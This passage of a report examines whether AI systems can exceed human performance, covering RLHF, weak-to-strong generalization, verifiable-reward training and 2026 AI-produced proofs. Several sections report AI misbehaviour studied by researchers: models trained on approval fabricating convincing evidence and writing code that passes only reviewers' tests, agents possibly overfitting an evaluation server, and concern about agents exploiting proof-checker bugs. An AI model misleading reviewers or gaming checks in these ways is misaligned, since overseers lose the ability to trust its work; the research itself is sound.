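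The version based on compression is more useful. Two diseases may look identical on examination, so doctors give both the same name. If 70% of the patients with that label have the first disease, a learner with only the examinations and the labels will be wrong about at least 30% of them, and so will the doctors. The learner's minimum error is at human level here because nothing the doctors recorded distinguishes the two diseases.

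### The theorem's experiments

Rodriguez Dominguez also tested these ideas. In the main experiment, three small language models learned from 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses to predict which response people had preferred. A mixed version combined each model's score for a response with the probability that another language model gave to that response.

| Model | Accuracy with human labels only | Accuracy with the best mixture |
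|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9% | 45.8% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% | 46.5% |

All six figures are below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two responses. Something probably went wrong in the training or the scoring, so the differences between the columns mean little. The test also used human preferences as the correct answers, so it couldn't detect a gap between human judgement and the truth.

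The results didn't show a floor with larger training sets either. Trained on human labels alone, RoBERTa-base rose from 34.9% with 2,000 examples to 45.7% with 16,000. At 8,000 examples, all three models did better with human labels alone than with the mixture.

Another experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the human-based score picked the correct one 69.6% of the time. Adding the second signal, which was whether the solution matched the answer key, raised this to 98.3% with equal weights and to 100% when the second signal counted for more. The experiment therefore shows only that a system does better when it is given the answers. In a similar test on programs, adding the correct verdicts with equal weight left accuracy at 48.1%, which the paper attributes to how it rescaled the scores.

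These experiments add almost nothing to the case for a human limit. All that remains of that case is the fairly modest point that a system can't correct an error humans share if nothing it learns from or already knows is relevant to that error.

### Signals that don't come from people

Any outside information about the truth can lower the floor, and enough of it removes the floor. In the age example, the model's guesses are all about 3 years too low, so a handful of birth dates would reveal the bias and let the developers correct it. If the bias varied between kinds of faces, they would need birth dates for many kinds of them.

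Running a program provides the same kind of information. If the program crashes on an empty list, a test with an empty list will expose the fault even if no reviewer would have noticed it.

Rodriguez Dominguez also counts retrieval, in which a system looks up documents, as a non-human signal. That seems right when the document is a table of measurements, but documents that people wrote may repeat the mistakes already in the labels. A signal helps to the extent that it is right where people are wrong, and this matters more than whether it came from a machine.

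### Choosing the better of two summaries

Many tasks have no such signal, but developers can still use people's ability to recognise answers better than any they could produce themselves.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this to train language models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They collected about 65,000 comparisons, in each of which a person read a post and chose the better of two summaries. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each summary a score r. The probability that a person would prefer summary A to summary B was

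1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

which has the same form as the Elo formula. A lead of one point means that people should prefer that summary about 73% of the time.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a summariser to earn high scores. It started as a copy of a network that imitated human-written summaries, and its reward for summary y of post x was

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

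where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the summariser and the original imitator give to the summary. The second term penalises the summariser for straying too far from human writing, and β sets the size of the penalty.

When a model was trained only to imitate human-written summaries, people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time. Summaries from a model a tenth of its size, trained on comparisons between summaries, were preferred 61% of the time. A larger model trained on comparisons was still preferred about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for its tendency to write longer summaries. Part of the reason is that a model trained to imitate learns to copy poor summaries along with good ones, while a model trained on comparisons learns which are better.

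So training on human judgement can make a model outperform its demonstrators. But these demonstrators were Reddit users summarising their own posts, and a professional editor might have written better summaries. The study also can't show whether a system can surpass human judgement, because it measured quality by human preferences.

The reward model was a weak point. When Stiennon and colleagues relaxed the penalty and trained harder for high scores, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually, people liked the higher-scoring summaries less. People could still see that these summaries were bad, so the problem was that the reward model imitated their judgement poorly, and new comparisons could presumably have corrected it. Training is harder to correct when people can't see what is wrong.

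### Training for approval

Suppose that out of 100 answers, 80 are right, 10 contain obvious mistakes and 10 contain subtle ones. Reviewers approve all the right answers, 10% of those with obvious mistakes and 70% of those with subtle mistakes, for a total of 88. If training turns every obvious mistake into a subtle one, they will approve 94. The system looks better, but only 80 of its answers are right, as before, and reviewers now approve 70% of the wrong ones, up from 40%.

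Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern in an experiment with real reviewers, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the summaries.) They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

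The reviewers were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer was written before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
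|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were correct hardly more often. On the passages, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one programming example, the trained model's code passed every test the reviewer wrote, though it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's code passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the reviewer's first test.

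Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for actual correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The models were therefore able to improve, but had been held back by a reward that didn't separate correct answers from merely convincing ones.

This is good evidence for a limit on human judgement, but only when people are short of time. People without a time limit gave the correct answers about the passages, so human judgement was good enough for the task when it had more time. The models were also small by current standards, and being right might be easier for a stronger model than being convincing. But a stronger model can also produce work that people couldn't check in a week.

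In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau (2026) expect this problem to arise when AI agents take over research on making AI safe. Much of that work has no clear standard of success, and they argue that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Training agents to satisfy reviewers would then leave mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share weights and training data may also share mistakes, so a hundred AI reviewers could be worth much less than a hundred people. This conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment, but it follows from the same arithmetic as the age example.

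### When a weaker model trains a stronger one

People can't yet test directly how well they would train a system that is far better than they are at most things. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute at OpenAI, with a weak language model in the role of the human. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models the student had recovered:

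performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half of the gap.

The students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family with a teacher about as good as GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. They did worst at predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10%. That was a bad sign for training from human feedback, which relies on this kind of prediction.

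A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot from earlier training on text, so the teacher's labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. A student that perfectly fit an unlimited number of labels would reproduce the teacher's mistakes and do no better than the teacher, as the Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem implies. In the experiments, however, students trained on limited data, and the teacher's mistakes were often harder to learn than the task itself. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes than smaller ones did.

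But mistakes that follow a simple pattern are easy to learn. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to imitate the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues reduced this imitation by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this change raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method didn't help on every task, and it could also make a student more confident in its own errors.

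The comparison with human teachers may be too optimistic. A language model has read so much human writing that it can probably imitate human mistakes more easily than those of a small neural network. The text the students learned from also included examples of people doing these tasks well, but a system that surpasses people would have no such examples.

By 2026, AI agents were searching for better methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days adapting earlier methods to a pair of small open models and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

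That is close to complete recovery on a kind of task that had gone badly in 2023, but the agents had an advantage that people supervising a superhuman system would lack. They could use a server that evaluated their methods, as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* explains. Measuring the recovered gap requires correct answers, so the search for a method depended on them even if the student's training did not. Anthropic says the main bottleneck is now designing measures that agents can optimise without overfitting. According to The Decoder, the improvement vanished in production, which suggests that the agents may have found a method that suited their test.

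### Robots with constrained teachers

In robotics, the limit often comes from the demonstrator's controls. People usually teach a robot arm by operating it remotely, and may be unable to make it do things they could easily do with their own hands.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitation learning doesn't generally aim to outperform the expert, though they mention exceptions, including their own line of work. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they combine an expert's examples with rewards for the learner's own actions, so that the learner can stop following the expert when it finds something better.

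Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, had people control a robot arm with a joystick that moved it along only one axis at a time. The demonstrations were slow and jerky, and so was a robot that imitated them. The researchers therefore used the demonstrations to learn what counts as progress and let the robot work out its own movements.

A network learned to estimate how close any situation is to the goal. In a demonstration that takes T steps, the situation at step t gets the value δ^(T−t), where δ is slightly less than 1. With δ = 0.95, a situation ten steps from the end has a value of 0.60, and the goal has a value of 1. The robot's reward for a movement is the increase in this value, whether or not a person made that movement.

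The robot can still reach situations that appear in no demonstration. An earlier method gave these a value of zero, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts. The new method estimates their values from the familiar situations before and after them. If the robot goes from 20 steps away from the goal to 10 steps away in four moves, the method assigns the situations in between distances of 17.5, 15 and 12.5 steps. The robot makes the same total progress in fewer moves, so it learns to take the shortcut.

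On a real robot arm, the resulting program picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, while a program that imitated the demonstrations took 100. The paper calls this ten times faster, though it is closer to eight. The method needs a task with a clear final state, because otherwise it can't measure progress.

In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) worked on tasks that people could hardly demonstrate. Operators used virtual-reality controls to make a robot carry a plate of small tomatoes, pass a marker between its hands and stand it upright, or pour wine into a glass it was holding. For each task, an AI coding agent wrote guardrails, programs that adjust the operator's commands before the robot carries them out. The guardrails for the plate task kept the robot's two arms at nearly the same height. After each round of ten attempts, the agent studied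 the recordings and revised the guardrails.

The team then trained a program to imitate the assisted attempts, including failed ones. The table gives the success rates.

| Who controlled the robot | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without guardrails | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Operator with guardrails by a human expert | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Operator with the agent's best guardrails | 70% | 90% | 90% |
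| Trained program with those guardrails | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained program without guardrails | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The trained program did far better than the unaided operators, but it never did better than the operators with the same guardrails, whose examples it had imitated. The guardrails improved those examples and helped again when the program was in control. On two of the tasks, the program beat the unaided operators even without guardrails, so it had evidently learned some of what the guardrails contributed.

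Each figure comes from only ten attempts, so six successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The agent's guardrails also probably look somewhat better than they are, because Song and colleagues picked the best of several rounds.

Neither robot was superhuman, since most people could carry a plate of tomatoes across a room and could probably pick up an object in much less than 12 seconds. The robots surpassed what people could show them through a joystick or a headset, and better controls would also have raised that limit.

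## Can language models get past what people have written?

A language model first learns to predict text, nearly all of which people wrote, and developers then usually train it on people's preferences. Neither kind of training can easily correct a mistake that people share. In mathematics and programming, however, a program can often check the answer. Developers have used such checks to train language models in a way that is more like AlphaGo Zero's training than like imitation, and by December 2026 language models had solved several problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

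### Rewarding answers that pass

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs a language model that already has some skill and a collection of problems with answer keys or tests. In a common version, each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ.
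2. A verifier checks them. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with the key, and for a program it runs the tests. A solution that passes gets a reward r of 1, and any other gets 0.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average r̄, using the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards: A = (r − r̄) / σ.
4. It then adjusts the model to make solutions with a positive A more likely and solutions with a negative A less likely, in proportion to A.

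If two of the eight solutions pass, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven pass, each correct solution gets only 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Training therefore mostly reinforces rare successes on hard problems and suppresses rare failures on easy ones.

Nobody has to demonstrate a solution or say which one looks better. But the reward is as crude as AlphaGo's was. It credits every word of a passing solution, including any detours, and even a bad argument that happens to reach the right number.

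The verifier serves the same purpose as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. Sampling is a partial and less effective substitute for search. AlphaGo Zero looked ahead from a position and usually found a better move than its network's first choice, whereas the model could already write all eight solutions. A model can also search within one solution by trying an approach in writing, noticing that it fails, and starting again.

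A language model trained on a fixed set of problems has no equivalent of the self-play opponent, which improves with the learner. The problems get easier as the model improves, until it learns nothing from most of them. The model also can't start from random output, as AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, because a program that wrote random words would never solve a maths problem. It starts from human text instead, as AlphaStar started from human replays.

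### Ability or reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

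and the expected pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in a test.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, solves the first problem on 30% of its attempts and the second on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
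| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model is better for someone who can make 128 attempts and has a way to tell which of them is right.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained on maths problems, and ran similar comparisons for programming and for maths problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher at k = 1. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then usually scored higher. On one set of science and maths problems, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128.

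In one training run that Yue and colleagues followed, the share of training problems the model solved in a single try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell. Nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could solve too. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that training had only made some of it more likely.

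With enough attempts, a model may get a right answer by luck, so the team read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. They also found that the base model would plausibly have written what the trained model wrote, though they tested this on only two problems.

Making a trained model's output more random did not restore all of the lost range. Six training algorithms gave similar results. With each, the trained model's pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one try) stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 tries), so the training was still far from making the base model's occasional successes reliable.

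This resembles AlphaGo, whose imitation network suggested better candidate moves than its stronger but less varied self-play network.

Pass@k is a limited measure of ability, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, because a program that picks words uniformly at random would also solve any problem given an astronomical number of attempts. The claim that the base model could already solve a problem is meaningful only if k is a practical number of attempts, and they used values up to about a thousand.

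### When every attempt fails

If all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the average and every A is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, even though such problems most require something new. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identify this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* as the reason the method stalls at the boundary of what a model can already solve.

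The signal becomes weak well before p reaches zero. A group of eight contains both successes and failures 99% of the time if p is 0.5, 57% of the time if p is 0.1, and 8% of the time if p is 0.01. At p = 0.001, more than 99 groups in 100 provide no signal. A Generals.io program that moves at random has the same problem.

A model can still learn to solve such a problem, but it has to improve in some other way, perhaps by practising the necessary skills on easier problems or by getting help.

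### Many steps in a row

Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all five right with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, and has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. If practice on single steps raises the 30% to 70%, the probability of getting all five right becomes 0.7^5, or about 17%. Eight attempts will then usually be enough, and the chance of success within 128 is nearly 100%, even though nobody taught the model to do the five-step problem.

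In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with four artificial systems of algebra, chosen so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. In one system, each element is a row of three letters. Combining two rows means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. So A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B.

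The researchers trained small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 one-operation problems and tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. After training, the models solved an average of 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. On the problems they solved, their mean success rate was about 60%. Accuracy on a long problem also correlated with the product of the accuracies on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

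This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, at least when they break up neatly into steps that the model can practise. It doesn't prove that the base model would have failed however many attempts it had. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and at that rate a thousand attempts would produce about 23 correct answers. Even a rise from 2.3% to 60% would be a large change for anyone using the model.

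Training also made several Llama and Gemma models worse at single-step skills they had already mastered, because the procedure maximises the average reward, and a gain in one skill can outweigh a loss in another. Wang and colleagues think this also explains the earlier pass@k results, since training will raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 if it makes likely successes nearly certain and unlikely ones rarer.

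### Help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues helped models with problems at the limit of their ability. They sampled up to 256 solutions to each training problem to measure how hard it was for a given model. They then chose ten problems that the model solved only after about 32 attempts and ten that were just out of reach at 256, and had a teacher write structured solutions. The model learned to imitate these twenty solutions, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to be hard but solvable. They ran this cycle three times.

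The researchers did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on two years of the AIME, an American maths contest for school students, and on a broader set of 500 maths problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

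Some of the starting scores look much too low. One of the five models, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt in this study, although DeepSeek reported 86% when it released the model. A limit on answer length may have cut off its reasoning, in which case part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

The new information also came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues found that a model which imitates a stronger model's worked solutions can solve problems that its base model can't, at every k (number of attempts) they tried. The two studies' results are mostly consistent, and the later study adds that a few well-chosen examples may be enough. The later study leaves open where those examples would come from if no person or model could solve the problem.

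### Which results conflict?

The results conflict only if one reads the 2025 paper as a general law that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base. Wang and colleagues found a counterexample to such a law, at the sampling budget they used. Even the newer study by Cai and colleagues contains an exception, in which ordinary reinforcement learning, without a teacher, raised the pass@256 of one model, Qwen3-8B, on all three tests. On one test it rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, though that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is about seven problems.

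The finding of Yue and colleagues seems sound as a description of how particular models did on contest maths. Their base models had probably been trained on a great deal of it, so they could already solve many problems occasionally, and further training could make them do so reliably. In the artificial algebra, by contrast, models had little relevant experience and could practise each step separately. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would change the result, and suggested that models might need to interact with an environment over many turns.

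The distinction between ability and reliability matters less as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability at each step can therefore make a model able to do a long task that it would otherwise almost always fail.

### The base model's boundary is not the human one

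The dispute is about whether training takes a model beyond its base model, and resolving it would do little to show whether a model can surpass people. The contest problems in these studies all have known solutions, and teenagers have found many of them. A small model that learns to solve a few more of these problems has gone beyond its base model but remains far below the best human.

A base model can also produce answers that people would not give. AlphaGo's imitation network gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 samples from it would have had a 63% chance of including the move at least once. By the pass@k standard, the network could already produce the move. No professional expected it, and AlphaGo could pick it out only because it could judge moves well. Even if reinforcement learning only found a base model's rare good answers and made them common, it could still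 produce results that surprise every expert.

### What models had solved by December 2026

A proof of an open problem is better evidence here than any contest score, because no one had written the answer down. AI systems produced a long series of such results in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, resolved in May; a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September; and hundreds of further answers from OpenAI in October. The results differ a good deal in how much people contributed and who checked them.

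*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Straightforward methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the corresponding exponent was 3. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

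For a list of a billion numbers, the first improvement saves less than 2% of the steps, all else being equal, so the result has no obvious practical use. But the assumptions were about the exponents, and many other hardness results depend on those assumptions. According to Vassilevska Williams's note on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it.

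On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

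### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on November 20 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and it implies very tight bounds on the number of primes below any given number. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 150 years. As late as August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove it, although it had made progress on a related problem. In October an AI proved a weaker statement, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how human experts worked through that proof.

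*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement of his joint work with Claude. Alpöge writes that he led them to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and to look for the analogous situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to a more general form of the hypothesis on November 16. The argument developed from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem.

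Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and no referee could have checked this much code by reading it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks it is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

The checking took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean's main mathematical library, certified that the library already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis vetted by experts, and that dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. They also certified that two independent tools had confirmed that his theorem was exactly the library's statement, and that several proof checkers, written by different people in different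 programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. One independent checker took less than half an hour to check the whole proof.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent do this without being asked to. But a system rewarded for passing a check gets the same reward whether it finds a proof or exploits a bug in the checker. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own soundness, and the communities used it on the Riemann proof.

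### What this says about the three claims

The literal demonstration limit applies to a system that only copies people, and these systems probably did more than that. They could test their work, and their developers had good reason to reward success. Like AlphaGo's victories, the proofs refute the broader claim that a system which starts from human data must stay at the human level. The proofs don't show how much of the success came from reinforcement learning, knowledge from human text, or the computation used on each problem.

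A system can also solve a problem that experts failed to solve without being better than the experts. If it tries a thousand open problems and solves five, those may be the five that suit it, and a good mathematician given as much time for each problem might have solved ten others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that this was a reasonable objection to earlier results. He argues that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named that problem in advance as a test more often than any other.

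He is right that selection can't explain this case very well. Still, a mathematician helped choose the route, and no one knows how soon people would have reached the result alone. Mowshowitz mentions that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a 940-page manuscript on a different possible proof, which Masullo himself says is far from ready. Showing that a system is superhuman at mathematics would require head-to-head tests with experts under stated conditions.

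A system can get past the judgement limit, producing work that its human evaluators cannot assess unaided, when its verdict comes from a verifier. No person could judge the Riemann proof by reading it on the day the communities certified it, but the proof was correct. Two weeks of work on a readable version might not be enough to change that. By November 22, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) was a 265-page draft that reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them. This example does not show that a system whose only reward is human approval could do the same.

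De Toffoli and Duede deny that such a result counts as a proof. They think a proof should be something mathematicians can share and gain insight from. By that standard, people still judge what counts as a proof, and 17 million lines of Lean fall well short. But the standard concerns what mathematics should be for, and the hypothesis is true whether or not anyone gains insight from the proof. The objection also applies to some of the results much more than others. Experts did work out the reasoning in the October proof, and two of them understood the 3SUM argument well enough to strengthen it.

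These results are little evidence against the claim that AI can only do tasks that people already do. People have long proved theorems, and "proving the Riemann hypothesis" counts as a new task only if tasks are defined that narrowly.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data was nearly exhausted as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and science. They reasoned that the most valuable new insights lie beyond what people know, so existing text can't contain them, and a system would have to learn by acting and seeing what happens. They also objected to human ratings, because a system never gets a reward for discovering a better strategy if the rater doesn't appreciate it.

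They also point out that people's ways of thinking contain mistakes. A system that had learned to reason like people of several thousand years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and one that copied the physicists of 1800 would have relied on Newton's mechanics. Experiments could have corrected either system, but further imitation would not have. The problem of shared errors therefore applies to methods of reasoning as well as to answers.

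The argument that systems need feedback from outside human opinion to go far beyond people has held up very well. One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated some 100 million more by working with a proof checker. However, AlphaProof also used human proofs to get started, and so did the systems that made the discoveries of 2026.

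Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that language models are a dead end because they learn what a person would say, not what will actually happen. He said that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so imitation can't even provide a useful starting point for learning from experience. The 2026 proofs are strong evidence against the claim about starting points, at least in mathematics, where models that began with human text reached the goal the verifier supplied.

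When Patel brought up models' success in mathematics, Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation alone, but has to learn about the physical world by observing it. His reply is hard to dismiss, since checking a proof by computer takes minutes and gives an unambiguous result, while a trial of a new drug takes years and its result may be ambiguous.

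### Do the gains spread to other tasks?

The most common objection to extrapolating from these results is that the gains may be limited to tasks whose answers can be checked. Yudkowsky, who is very worried about what AI will soon be able to do, expects the methods to reach "anything you can definitely test". That covers a lot, including much of the work of improving AI, but it leaves out most of law, history, management and politics.

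*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compares versions of a model after successive stages of training. The stage that concentrated on checkable problems raised the model's scores considerably in mathematics, programming and science, but made little difference on general tests of which responses users would prefer. Scores on those preference tests rose sharply only after a later stage whose rewards included predictions of human preferences. The tests probably measure style as well as quality, so they could have missed some improvement in reasoning. Taken at face value, though, the results suggest that skill at checkable problems doesn't automatically carry over to open questions, and that developers who wanted better answers to those questions had to go back to human judgement.

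Alpöge's account offers some evidence on the other side. A proof checker doesn't measure how promising a half-formed plan is, and he describes dozens of times when Claude's suggestions left him in awe. One suggestion was how long to make a chain of constructions that the argument depends on. That kind of judgement is more general than the ability to pass a test, and Claude may have acquired it because good plans lead to proofs that pass.

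If so, a model can learn to judge the steps of a task from a verifier that checks only the final result. Go worked this way too, since the rules score only the final board, yet AlphaGo Zero learned to recognise good positions in the middle of a game. But both kinds of judgement developed in fields where final results can be checked. Historians have no such check on their sense of which explanations are promising, so it is much less clear what would train a model to judge this better than they do.

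## What limits performance above the human level, and how can it be measured?

Every task has its own limit on performance, and human ability is not a general ceiling. No player can do better than perfect play in a game, and no forecaster can remove the uncertainty that the available information leaves. A system usually runs out of time or computing power before it reaches either limit.

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best performance the task allows. A system can surpass people by no more than this distance, and some tasks have no headroom. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and any adult who has learned the game can force one, so no computer can beat them.

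Image labelling leaves only a little room to exceed human performance. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and in its yearly contest a program had five guesses at each photograph's category. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives an error rate of 5.1% for the better of two trained annotators, so a program could beat that person by at most 5.1 percentage points. The achievable lead is probably smaller, because some photographs fit several categories or carry the wrong label. The human error rate is also a rough estimate, because it comes from 1,500 photographs, with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, and hardly anyone practises this task.

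| Task | What sets the limit | Headroom above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Perfect play is a draw | None |
| ImageNet labelling | Ambiguous photographs and wrong labels | At most about 5 percentage points |
| Weather forecasting | Gaps in the measurements | Depends on how far ahead the forecast looks |
| Go | Perfect play, which nobody knows | At least about 1,300 Elo points |

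The figure for Go is the difference between the rating of the strongest AlphaGo Zero and the highest human rating, taken from two similar but not identical scales. It is a minimum estimate of the gap between the best human play and perfect play, because AlphaGo Zero was not perfect either.

### Distance from perfect play

Measuring a program's distance from perfect play requires knowing what perfect play is. For checkers, the game Arthur Samuel's program learned, a team at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In chess, computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, so anyone can count a program's mistakes in those endings. But chess and full-sized Go are far too large for a computer to work through from the first move.

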